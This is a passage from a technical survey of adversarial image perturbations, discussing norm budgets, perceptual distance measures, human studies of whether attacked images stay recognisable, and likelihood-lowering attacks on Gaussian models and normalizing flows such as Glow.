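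The same is true of photographs. Sharif and colleagues measured two examples from earlier work, in which slightly rotating and shifting photographs of a dog and a horse made a classifier label them a cat and a truck. A person would still recognise the animals, but in each image at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the ℓ2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87.

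A norm budget excludes many changes that viewers would not mind. An attacker who stays within the budget may therefore miss the easiest attack, and a density model whose likelihoods are stable at 8/255 may still be unstable when the image is shifted by one pixel.

### Large enough budgets are not sufficient

The failure of sufficiency is more serious here, because it lets an attack count as successful even when it has changed the meaning of the image. Goodfellow's lecture slides, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), give examples from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. One 7 and one 9 in the dataset are 3.21 apart in ℓ2 distance, whereas shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 moves it 8.4. In his examples, the ℓ0 norm (the number of changed pixels), the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the ℓ2 norm all place digits of different classes closer together than a digit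 and its noisy copy.

The 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart in ℓ∞, well above the budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 that researchers commonly use for digits, but this doesn't establish that such budgets preserve a digit's appearance. An image outside the dataset could be closer to the 7 and still look like a 9 to a person. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and raise black background to 0.4, and one with a budget of 0.5 could turn any digit into uniform grey.

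In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether changes within the budget could make people see a different digit. Their attack takes a digit, finds the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moves the digit towards it within the budget. They counted an attack as successful when at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. It succeeded on 21 of 100 images at ε = 0.3 and on 37 at ε = 0.4. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits, which raised the success rate to 26% at ε = 0.3 and 88% at ε = 0.4.

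Tramèr and colleagues call the familiar kind of attack, in which a harmless change alters the model's output, a sensitivity-based adversarial example. If the meaning changes and the output stays the same, they call the result an invariance-based one. (This resembles the Type I attack on VAEs, but with an upper limit on the change rather than a lower one.) Writing $\mathcal{O}$ for the label that people give and ⊥ for "no recognisable digit", they define the smallest change of meaning for an image $x$ of class $y$ as

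$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \perp\}\}$$

The safe limit may be even lower for the recognisability constraint, since a digit smeared until it is unreadable also violates it. A model that gives the same answer everywhere within a budget above $\epsilon^*(x)$ must be wrong about some image in that region. One of the tested models came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could make it abandon the correct label. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with the human labellers 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the correct label.

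Defences made this worse. On the successful examples at 0.4, an undefended network's labels matched people's 51% of the time, while those of a defended model called Binary-ABS matched only 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues explain that normal tests miss the problem because MNIST digits are so neatly centred and straightened that the dataset may contain no images like the ones they made. The same problem applies to generative models. If a perturbation within the budget has turned a 3 into a 5, a VAE that still reconstructs a 3 meets Barrett and colleagues' criterion of robustness, even though it has reconstructed the wrong digit.

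Sharif and colleagues asked separate groups of people to label original photographs, photographs changed to fool only a classifier, and photographs changed to mislead people too. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

| Budget | Images | Original | Changed to fool a classifier | Changed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, between 4% and 5% of pixels on average | digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
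| ℓ2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The changes within each row are about the same size, so their effect on appearance depends heavily on which pixels change and in which directions. A test that finds one attack harmless at a given budget therefore doesn't show that another attack is harmless at the same budget. This matters for likelihoods because an attacker who optimises a density has no particular reason to avoid the directions that confuse people.

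These results, however, come from perturbations much larger than 8/255, which is 8 levels. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, and an ℓ2 change of 6 is equivalent to changing every value by about 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues note that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. Tramèr and colleagues cite an example at 16/255 in which a cat takes on the look of a printed shower curtain, but it seems fair to assume that changes within 8/255 preserve the meaning of most photographs.

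*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested whether people notice perturbations by showing them an ImageNet photograph and an attacked copy one after the other. Viewers called the pair different in 7% of cases at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255, compared with 4.1% for identical pairs. At 8/255, it is therefore much safer to claim that attacked images remain recognisable than that nobody will notice the change.

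An ℓ2 budget protects small objects less than large ones. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that change is smaller than the 28 produced by a uniform shift of 8 levels on a 512×512 image.

### Distances modelled on perception

Since the norms compare pixels one by one, an obvious remedy is a distance that compares structure. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares small patches. For two patches with means $\mu_a, \mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2, \sigma_b^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

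$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the denominator away from zero. The value for a whole image is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1. The covariance still compares values at the same position, so a slight rotation can lower the score drastically. The horse and its rotated copy score only 0.36. Sharif and colleagues also give an example in which images of different people score high. A portrait and a copy with another actor's face score 0.95, while the portrait and a noisy copy of itself score 0.87, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept the copy with the other actor's face and reject the noisy one.

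SSIM is still used to limit perturbations. *DASH* (2025), which combines existing attacks on classifiers, uses it instead of a norm and reports similar results with LPIPS, a learned distance. The paper also lists the Fréchet Inception Distance among the measures that match human perception better, but that distance compares collections of images, so it cannot limit the change to a single image.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) uses a network trained to classify photographs. The network processes both images, and the distance compares its internal activations at several layers. Laidlaw and colleagues scale the activations at each position to length 1, divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions, and join everything into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is then

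$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

They use it to approximate what they call the perceptual threat model, the set of all adversarial images that a person cannot distinguish from the original. The exact version would need a true perceptual distance and a threshold that may differ from image to image, and nobody can compute either efficiently. Laidlaw and colleagues attack classifiers, but the same limit would suit a density-lowering attack:

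$$\min_{x'}\; \log p(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

When a network defines the distance $d$ between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, clipping cannot return $x'$ to the permitted set. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) instead subtracts a penalty $\lambda \max(0, d(x,x') - \epsilon)$ from the attacker's objective, where $\epsilon$ is the distance limit. It tries values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100, and if the final image still lies outside the limit, it moves the image back inside.

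In their study, LPIPS correlated at r = 0.94 with how often viewers noticed a change. That figure compares averages for whole attacks at given budgets, so it is weaker evidence about any single image. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, viewers noticed changes in 9% of the images from a version of PGD adapted to LPIPS and 27% of those from LPA. The PGD version may have used less of its allowance, but either way the limit alone does not determine how visible the change is.

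A learned distance is also a neural network that an attacker can target. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used 12,227 sets of a reference image and two distorted copies, for which all viewers had agreed on the copy closer to the reference. They added imperceptible changes to the closer copy until a metric ranked it as the more distant one. Every metric they tested, including LPIPS, was susceptible. In one example, a root-mean-square change of 2.1 levels reversed LPIPS's ranking.

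A small distance is therefore not necessary for an image to look the same. Limiting an attacker with such a metric would wrongly forbid some invisible changes. It would be worse if the limit allowed changes that people notice. LPA gives better evidence on this second weakness because it optimises within the LPIPS limit itself. At a limit of 1, viewers noticed the changes in 45% of its images.

Combining measures helps only partly. Sharif and colleagues point out that a rule requiring two conditions still excludes every harmless image that either condition excludes. A rule accepting either condition still admits every harmful image that either one admits. For example, a rule that accepts either a small rotation or a small-norm change readmits the rotated horse, but it also admits all the altered digits that the norm let through.

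*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures side by side because individual measures can give conflicting results on adversarial images and attackers can optimise against them. Six compare each attacked image with its original, which suits them to testing whether the change is invisible. Two rate the attacked image alone, which suits them to testing its quality, and the last compares collections of images. None directly tests whether the image's meaning is preserved.

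There is reason to doubt that any formula for the distance between images can fully match human labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image $x$, all images of the same class are closer to $x$ than any image of another class. Such a distance would allow perfect classification from one labelled example of each class, by giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Constructing it is therefore at least as hard as solving the recognition task. This result covers only distances that match human labels without error, so an imperfect distance may still be good enough for a particular attack. The result also does not apply to whether a perturbation is invisible, which can be tested without knowing what the image shows.

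### Texture, colour and latent codes

Another approach keeps a limit on each pixel but adapts it to the picture. A change of 8 levels is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Croce and Hein make attacks on a few pixels less noticeable by also controlling the change at each one. A simple limit based on texture would be

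$$|\delta_i| \le \kappa\,\sigma_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the values around pixel $i$ and κ is a constant. With κ = 0.5, a patch of sky that varies by 2 levels allows a change of 1 level, and grass that varies by 30 allows 15. However, local variation is also large along outlines. In a handwritten digit the strokes are only a few pixels wide, so unless the rule treats outlines separately, it is most generous exactly where the meaning lies.

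Chen and colleagues describe two further kinds of limit. One measures differences in perceived colour, and the other limits how much an image's broad, low-frequency structure can change, so that most of the change goes into fine detail. Their own attack also favours fine detail, which they consider less perceptible. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view, criticising ordinary pixel attacks for their texture-like noise. It produces mainly low-frequency changes, which its authors consider more coherent. Fine grain and faint shading can both go unnoticed, so frequency alone does not determine whether a change is visible.

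Shaar and colleagues get their smoother changes by working in the latent space of Stable Diffusion's VAE. They encode a photograph, adjust the code to mislead a classifier, and decode the result. A small change to the code can change the picture a lot, and they acknowledge that clipping the code has no principled equivalent in pixel norms. They therefore add a penalty, with weight 10, for the average amount by which changes to pixel values exceed a budget of 16/255.

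An average penalty is a weak safeguard because a large change to a small area barely raises it. Each 256×256 image has 196,608 values. If all 768 values in a 16×16 square exceed the budget by 0.5, half the full brightness range, the penalty is only 10 × 0.5 × 768/196,608, or about 0.02. The attacker can easily raise the classification loss by more than that. Encoding and decoding alter the photograph slightly even without an attack, so part of the visible difference may not come from the perturbation.

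### Attacks without a stated limit

Some attacks set no explicit budget. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) hides a chosen object in a photograph from models that describe images in words, while people should still find the picture usable. The main experiments impose no norm limit, but the algorithm takes $N$ steps and moves each pixel value by at most $\alpha$ per step, so no value can change by more than $N\alpha$. A reader needs both $N$ and $\alpha$ to compare such an attack with one that states a budget.

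The definition of an unrestricted adversarial example also drops the source image. Laidlaw and colleagues, following a 2018 proposal by Brown and colleagues, describe it as any input to which a classifier gives one label and people another. This removes the need to choose a distance, but it requires human judgement for every image and counts ordinary mistakes as attacks. Tramèr and colleagues kept a limit in their own definition for a similar reason. Without one, an attacker who wants a digit misclassified as a 3 could look for an unmodified 8 that the model already misclassifies that way. For density models, the out-of-distribution photographs to which Glow gives high likelihoods would all count as adversarial examples, although nobody has altered them.

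## How people see perturbed images

An experiment with human observers can test directly what a perturbation budget only assumes. Researchers have asked observers three different questions, and it is easy to mistake the answer to one for the answer to another:

- naming: what does the picture show?
- bias: which of two options does the picture resemble more, even if neither fits?
- noticing: has someone altered the picture?

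Results for the same perturbed image can differ depending on what people are asked to do. Nearly everyone may correctly name a perturbed photograph of a bird, while half of them notice a strange grain. If they then have to say whether the bird looks more like a cat or a truck, slightly more than half may pick the one the attacker chose. Of these three tasks, only the naming task tests the recognisability constraint.

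### Naming the object

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 participants photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", to classify each photograph. The researchers designed perturbations to make ten networks mistake one class for the other, changing each pixel value by at most 32 levels out of 255 (the ℓ∞ size). As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture, and the flipped versions changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

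Participants made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data again and gives the difference in error rates as 4 to 9 percentage points. People who see an image only briefly are therefore sensitive to the direction of a perturbation as well as its size. But they also make mistakes on unaltered photographs seen that briefly, so this is a poor test of whether an image is still recognisable. Elsayed and colleagues state that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. Their evidence is the printed examples, which readers can judge for themselves, and an email survey of 13 participants about one image, a spider that people had often mistaken for a snake under time pressure.

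Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog task without a time limit on 50 new participants. The error rate was 13.5% with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, so most of the pictures were still recognisable. But because the task offered only two answers, participants who could not tell which animal they saw would still guess correctly half the time. If all the errors came from guessing, participants could not tell in about 27% of trials with the aligned perturbation.

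Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They showed pictures to 119 online participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The photographs measured 224×224 pixels, and the perturbations had an ℓ2 budget of 30. Perturbations optimised against an ordinary network barely changed people's answers. When the network had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against 11% for random guessing. The share of answers that no longer matched the original animal changed little for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time does not seem to explain the result.

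Gaziv and colleagues call this budget low because people can tolerate random noise of the same size. It is still about two and a half times the largest ℓ2 change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows on such a photograph. Spread evenly, it shifts each pixel value by about 20 levels. Elsayed and colleagues used 32 levels but caused far fewer errors, so size alone cannot explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a robust network ignores meaningless texture, so an attacker can change its classification only by drawing parts of another animal.

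The same thing happens to some images at the standard budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a robust network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and it misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then named the object in each of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The published totals imply that the three people were right about 64% of the time. Each did at least 21% worse than on the clean versions.

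Bartoldson and colleagues count an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four observers named it correctly, or if one observer did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the observers agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect produced a picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

The 727 images are 7% of the whole test set, which supports the assumption that changes within 8/255 preserve the meaning of most photographs. The figure is rough because the observers were few and belonged to the team, and they saw the clean versions last, when practice may have helped them. Some of the images may have been hard to name even before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would name 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly, but they assume that people would correctly name all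 7,371 images the observers did not see.

Defending a generative model can change what the remaining adversarial examples look like. If developers make a density model more robust, the attacks that still work may be those that alter the picture's meaning. In that case, evidence from people who viewed attacks on the undefended model would no longer apply.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) measured how people's recognition fails as changes to an image grow. Like the Type I attacks, his attack changes the image greatly while the classifier still labels it correctly. Five participants gave 260 usable answers about CIFAR-10 photographs, choosing from the ten categories or "cannot tell". No participant saw the same photograph at two levels of perturbation. For comparison, Borji added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the same photographs.

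| ℓ2 size | Correct, attacked | Correct, random noise | "Cannot tell", attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untouched) | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

The classifier was right 100% of the time at every size. Each figure for attacked images comes from only 12 to 23 answers, too few to separate the attack from random noise, but the fall from 88% to 8% is far too large to be chance. A budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74 on these images, less than the 2.5 at which participants still did as well as on untouched photographs. Participants also failed on 15% of the untouched photographs, so researchers who did not test clean images would blame the attack for failures it did not cause.

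Other models are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of perturbed images. At perturbation size 8, people correctly named 37% of Borji's attacked images, while a second classifier named 64% and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, named 66%. On the images of Bartoldson and colleagues, people did better than GPT-4, with 64% correct compared to 44%.

### Slight shifts in choice

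Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which neither available answer was correct. For example, they perturbed a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked participants whether it showed a cat or a dog. Participants chose the targeted class more often than chance, which damage to the image alone could not explain. The effect was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

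Veerabadran and colleagues tested for such a bias without a time limit, at ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, one perturbed towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck". The photograph showed neither. They had to say which copy looked more cat-like or, in other blocks of trials, more truck-like. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the cleaner copy.

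At a perturbation budget of 2 levels, people chose as the attack predicted in 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations did so in 85.3%. Across all four budgets, the average human bias was 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

A rate of 52% is two choices in every hundred above chance, and it took hundreds of participants to detect. It is also almost no evidence about recognition, because both copies show the same object and the question makes people ignore it. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to classify single attacked images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. The 52% is therefore not evidence that people and networks fail alike, or that a perturbation of 2 levels has changed what a photograph shows.

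Forced choices can also produce agreement between people and networks for trivial reasons. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines give to adversarial images, even images resembling television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed the interpretation of this result in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement depended on which images and answer options the experimenter selected, and that participants could make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. For example, people can easily match an orange blob with "basketball" when the alternative is "zebra", even if they would not call it a basketball unprompted. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

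### Noticing the alteration

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice attacks with no norm limit. Three of the attacks recolour a photograph and three use diffusion models to alter it. The 346 participants first passed a test for colour blindness and a practice task. Each then rated 50 untouched ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Images from all six attacks failed to pass as unmodified.

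An attack passed if its images' average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs, with enough data to rule out a larger difference. Fazlija and colleagues chose this equivalence test because failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two sets of images look equally real. With ten participants, even a fairly visible attack might show no significant difference.

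The participants did not have to name what the images showed. People can still recognise a lizard in an implausible shade of green, so an attack can fail this test of realism badly and still satisfy the recognisability constraint. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as an attacked image that people give the original label and, as a separate condition, find about as real as an unmodified one.

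How often people notice a change also depends on what they can compare it with. The 39% that Laidlaw and colleagues measured at 8/255 came from viewers who saw the original and the attacked copy in succession. In the survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants judged single images, but they first saw an example of a strong perturbation. The 50 images were ten photographs in five versions each, one untouched and four perturbed at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Someone who knows what grain to look for and has seen a cleaner version should notice more than someone who sees one picture on a web page. These designs are suited to testing whether a perturbation is invisible even to a suspicious viewer, but they overstate how often it would raise suspicion in ordinary use.

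### Attacks on generative models

All the experiments described so far used perturbations made to mislead classifiers or to preserve their labels. There is much less evidence of how people see images perturbed to attack generative models. In the house-number test by Kos and colleagues, 4 of the 12 attacked images looked like the target digit or could pass for it. If an attack counts as a success only when the image can't be read as anything but the original digit, the number of successes drops from 11 to 7 or 8.

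The researchers made this count themselves by inspecting the images, and they knew both the original digit and the target. With only 12 images, if 8 are unambiguous, the true share could be from about 35% to 90%. The perturbations in this attack were fairly large, with an average root-mean-square change of about 13 levels, so the result does not apply to likelihood attacks at 8 levels.

The results of Bartoldson and colleagues are the closest guide to how people would see density-lowering perturbations at 8/255, and they suggest that most images would remain recognisable. It is unclear how well these results apply, because perturbations optimised against a likelihood could resemble those optimised against an ordinary classifier, which people mostly ignore, or those optimised against a robust one, which can make people see a different object.

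Perturbations that raise density need the opposite check, which is whether people still see nothing that belongs to the training data. Gaziv and colleagues started some attacks from uniform noise, and at an ℓ2 budget of 30, participants chose the target animal about 70% of the time. Participants had to pick one of nine animals and could not answer "nothing", and Gaziv and colleagues concede that the pictures were often unconvincing for some targets. Still, noise perturbed at that budget does not necessarily stay meaningless to people.

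None of these experiments asked artists about their own work, so they don't show whether artists would accept protective perturbations on their paintings. A naming task would be far too lenient a test, because artists also need acceptable quality. A study should instead ask artists "Would you publish this version?" about protected and untouched copies in random order, without telling them which is which. The untouched copies are necessary because some artists might reject any small digital copy of their work. Approval from other viewers is weaker evidence, because the artist knows the original better than anyone.

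### A test of recognisability

Before calling the images from an attack recognisable, researchers should test those images on people, as results from another model or another attack may not transfer. The experiments above suggest the following procedure:

1. Show one image at a time and ask "What does this picture show?" Offer the dataset's categories and "cannot tell", and do not mention attacks.
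2. Leave the image on the screen until the participant answers. Add a separate test at about 200 milliseconds only if the real viewers would merely glance at the picture.
3. Prepare three versions of every source image: untouched, attacked, and altered by the same perturbation flipped. Show each participant only one version of any image.
4. Use easy, untouched images to detect careless participants, and set the rule for excluding them in advance.

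Comparing the attacked image with the untouched version shows whether the attack has harmed recognition. If the flipped version causes as many errors as the attack, the likely cause is general damage to the image rather than the attack's specific pattern.

The "cannot tell" option separates unreadable images from misleading ones. In the digit experiment for *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), participants had to answer with a digit from 0 to 9, so even an unreadable shape counted as a digit. Careless answers are also a risk, since that experiment's checks excluded 154 of 400 participants.

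The pass mark should follow the logic of Fazlija and colleagues. Researchers choose the largest acceptable drop in correct naming, for example 5 percentage points, and the attack passes only if the data rule out a larger drop. If people name 95% of the untouched images correctly and the attack doesn't lower that rate, an experiment needs about 235 independent answers each for the untouched and perturbed images to have an 80% chance of passing at the usual 5% error level. If people name only 85% of the untouched images correctly, as in Borji's pilot, it needs about 630 each. Repeated answers from the same person or about the same image are not independent, so real experiments need more.

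Observers can name most perturbed images correctly on average and still misread some of them. If seven of ten observers name an image correctly, the true rate for that image could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so a claim about a single image needs many more observers. For attacks on a VAE, a second group should name the reconstructions without seeing the inputs, because someone who has just seen the digit 7 may read it into a blurred reconstruction. For density-raising attacks on noise, observers should answer "cannot tell" as often for the attacked noise as for the original noise, within a margin chosen in advance.

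## Lowering the likelihood in Gaussian models and normalizing flows

The perturbation that lowers a Gaussian density the most has a formula, whereas for most density models an attacker can only search for it and may not find it. Pope and colleagues derive the formula for a linear flow, which maps a vector $z$ of independent standard Gaussian variables to an image $x = Az + \mu$. The images therefore have a Gaussian density with mean $\mu$ and covariance $K = AA^\top$.

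### The worst perturbation of a Gaussian

The covariance factorises as $K = U \Lambda U^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in the space of images, and the diagonal entries $\lambda_i$ of $\Lambda$ are the variances of the images along those directions. The images vary a lot along some directions and only a little along others.

Let $a = U^\top \delta$ be the perturbation in these coordinates and $c = U^\top(\mu - x)$ the step from the image to the mean. (The main text of the preprint misprints $c$, but the proof in its appendix has this form.) Up to a constant, the log-density of the perturbed image is minus one half of a weighted squared distance from the mean, so under an ℓ2 budget the attacker solves

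$$\max_{a}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(a_i - c_i)^2}{\lambda_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

The sum is convex in $a$, so its maximum lies on the boundary and the attacker spends the whole budget. Introducing a multiplier $\eta$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $(a_i - c_i)/\lambda_i = \eta a_i$, or

$$a_i = \frac{c_i}{1 - \eta \lambda_i}$$

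Several values of $\eta$ can give $a$ the length $\epsilon$. The largest, which is at least $1/\lambda_{\min}$, gives the maximum. The denominators are then negative (or zero, in the special case below), so the perturbation pushes the image away from the mean. It weights thin directions most heavily because their denominators are closest to zero.

If the image is exactly at the mean, every $c_i$ is zero and the attacker puts the whole budget into the thinnest direction. The log-density falls by

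$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\lambda_{\min}}$$

This loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. For example, suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.01, and the budget is 0.3. A step of length 0.3 along the low-variance direction lowers the log-likelihood by 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 nats, while a step of the same length along the high-variance direction lowers it by 0.045 nats.

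Images away from the mean, as most are, are easier to attack. Suppose an image lies one standard deviation from the mean in each direction, at distances of 1 and 0.1. Solving for $\eta$ gives about 133, and the attack moves the image 0.2999 along the thin direction, out of a budget of 0.3. This takes the image from one standard deviation to four along that direction and lowers the log-likelihood by 7.5 nats.

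A random step of the same length lowers the log-likelihood less on average. Starting from the mean, the expected drop is $\epsilon^2/2$ times the average of $1/\lambda_i$ over all $D$ directions. In the two-dimensional example that is 2.3 nats, about half the worst case. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step usually has only a tiny component along any single direction. If one direction has variance 0.01 and all the others have variance 1, the random step lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.046 nats, while the attack lowers it by 4.5. Testing a model with random noise would therefore reveal almost nothing about its worst case.

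Photographs have thin directions, along which they vary little, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If two neighbours have equal variances and a correlation of 0.95, their sum varies 39 times as much as their difference. A small perturbation therefore lowers the density most when it brightens one pixel and darkens the next, which produces a fine texture. The flow's map from image to latent vector stretches thin directions most, by a factor of 10 where the variance is 0.01. This description is also useful for deep flows, although their thin directions change from one image to another.

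### One perturbation for every image

An attacker may want a single perturbation to add to every image without computing anything for each one. Pope and colleagues solve this case too. Averaged over images from the model, the terms that depend on an image's position cancel, and the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top K^{-1} \delta$$

The best universal perturbation therefore has length $\epsilon$ and points either way along the direction of smallest variance, $\lambda_{\min}$. It lowers the log-likelihood by $\epsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$ on average, exactly as much as the best attack at the mean.

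Losses for individual images vary widely around the average. In the example, the universal perturbation moves an image at +0.1 along the thin direction to +0.4, for a loss of 7.5 nats. An image at −0.1 moves through the mean to +0.2 and loses only 1.5 nats. An attacker who can see the second image would push it the other way and cause the full 7.5-nat loss. Some images become more probable, such as one at −0.3, which moves to the mean.

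### The price of adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a model to attacked inputs, recomputing the attacks as the model changes. It is the best-known defence for classifiers. In a density model, however, the probabilities must add up to 1, so spreading density over attacked images unavoidably leaves less for genuine ones.

The Gaussian example gives the exchange rate. Suppose the attacker pushes images by $\epsilon$ along the thin direction, half of them each way. The attacked images have variance $\lambda + \epsilon^2$ there, or 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and maximum likelihood fits that value. With a fitted variance $\lambda'$, genuine images lose on average

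$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda'} - 1\right)$$

nats compared with the correct fit, while the universal attack now costs only $\epsilon^2/(2\lambda')$. The table adds a compromise in which half of the training images are attacked.

| Training images | Fitted variance | Loss on genuine images (nats) | Further loss under attack (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| genuine only | 0.01 | 0 | 4.5 |
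| half genuine, half attacked | 0.055 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| attacked only | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The compromise removes over 80% of the damage, and its drawback is less than two thirds as large as that of full adversarial training. Full adversarial training also makes the model worse at telling images that are unusual along the thin direction from ordinary ones, which the table doesn't show. An image 0.3 from the mean in that direction is three standard deviations out under the correct fit, but within one standard deviation after full adversarial training.

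Pope and colleagues also say that the variance grows by a factor of $(1+\alpha)^m$ over $m$ rounds of repeated training. This exponential growth appears to require an attack budget $\epsilon$ that grows in proportion to the refitted standard deviation. Each round of attacks adds $\epsilon^2$ to the variance, so to multiply the variance by $1+\alpha$ every time, $\epsilon^2$ must equal $\alpha$ times the current fitted variance.

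With an initial variance of 0.01 and $\epsilon^2 = 0.001$, so that $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives a variance of 1.17 after 50 rounds, by which time the budget has grown elevenfold. If the budget stays fixed and each round perturbs the already perturbed images, the variance is only 0.01 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.06. Ordinary adversarial training starts again from the genuine images every round, so the variance settles at 0.011. The trade-off between clean and attacked likelihood exists in all three cases, but under a fixed budget it does not worsen exponentially with more training.

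### Attacks on Glow and Real NVP

There is no formula for the worst perturbation of a deep flow, so the attacker follows the gradient of the likelihood score with respect to the pixels. In Pope and colleagues' experiments on deep flows, $\epsilon$ is the most that each pixel value can change, on a scale of 0 to 255.

Glow normally averages 3.4 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. The attack raised this average to 14 with changes of at most 2 levels, and to 2.0 × 10⁶ with changes of at most 8. On bedroom photographs from the LSUN scene dataset, it raised Glow's average from 2.4 to 27.0.

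Even a change of 2 levels raises Glow's score on these photographs to 14 bits per dimension, much worse than the 8 bits needed by a model that gives all values equal probability. The total for each photograph rises by about 32,600 bits. Viewers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues rarely noticed changes of this size, so the attack doesn't depend on visibly degrading the picture. These results don't settle whether the low likelihood is a mistake by the model.

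Pope and colleagues call Real NVP, like the other flow they tested, extremely sensitive to attacks that lower the density of in-distribution images or raise the density of out-of-distribution ones. Their comparison with random changes matters because a change in an average direction can do far less damage than one in the worst direction, as the Gaussian case shows.

Enormous values are less informative than they look. Suppose a developer replaces Glow's density $p$ with $0.99p + 0.01u$, where $u$ is uniform over all possible pixel values. No image can then score above 8.002 bits per dimension, and a genuine image's score rises by at most 0.000005. This change would reduce the figure of two million to about 8, but a detector with its threshold at 4.0 would make almost the same decisions and still reject the attacked photographs. Its decision depends on whether the score crosses the threshold,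 and a score of 14 was already far above it.

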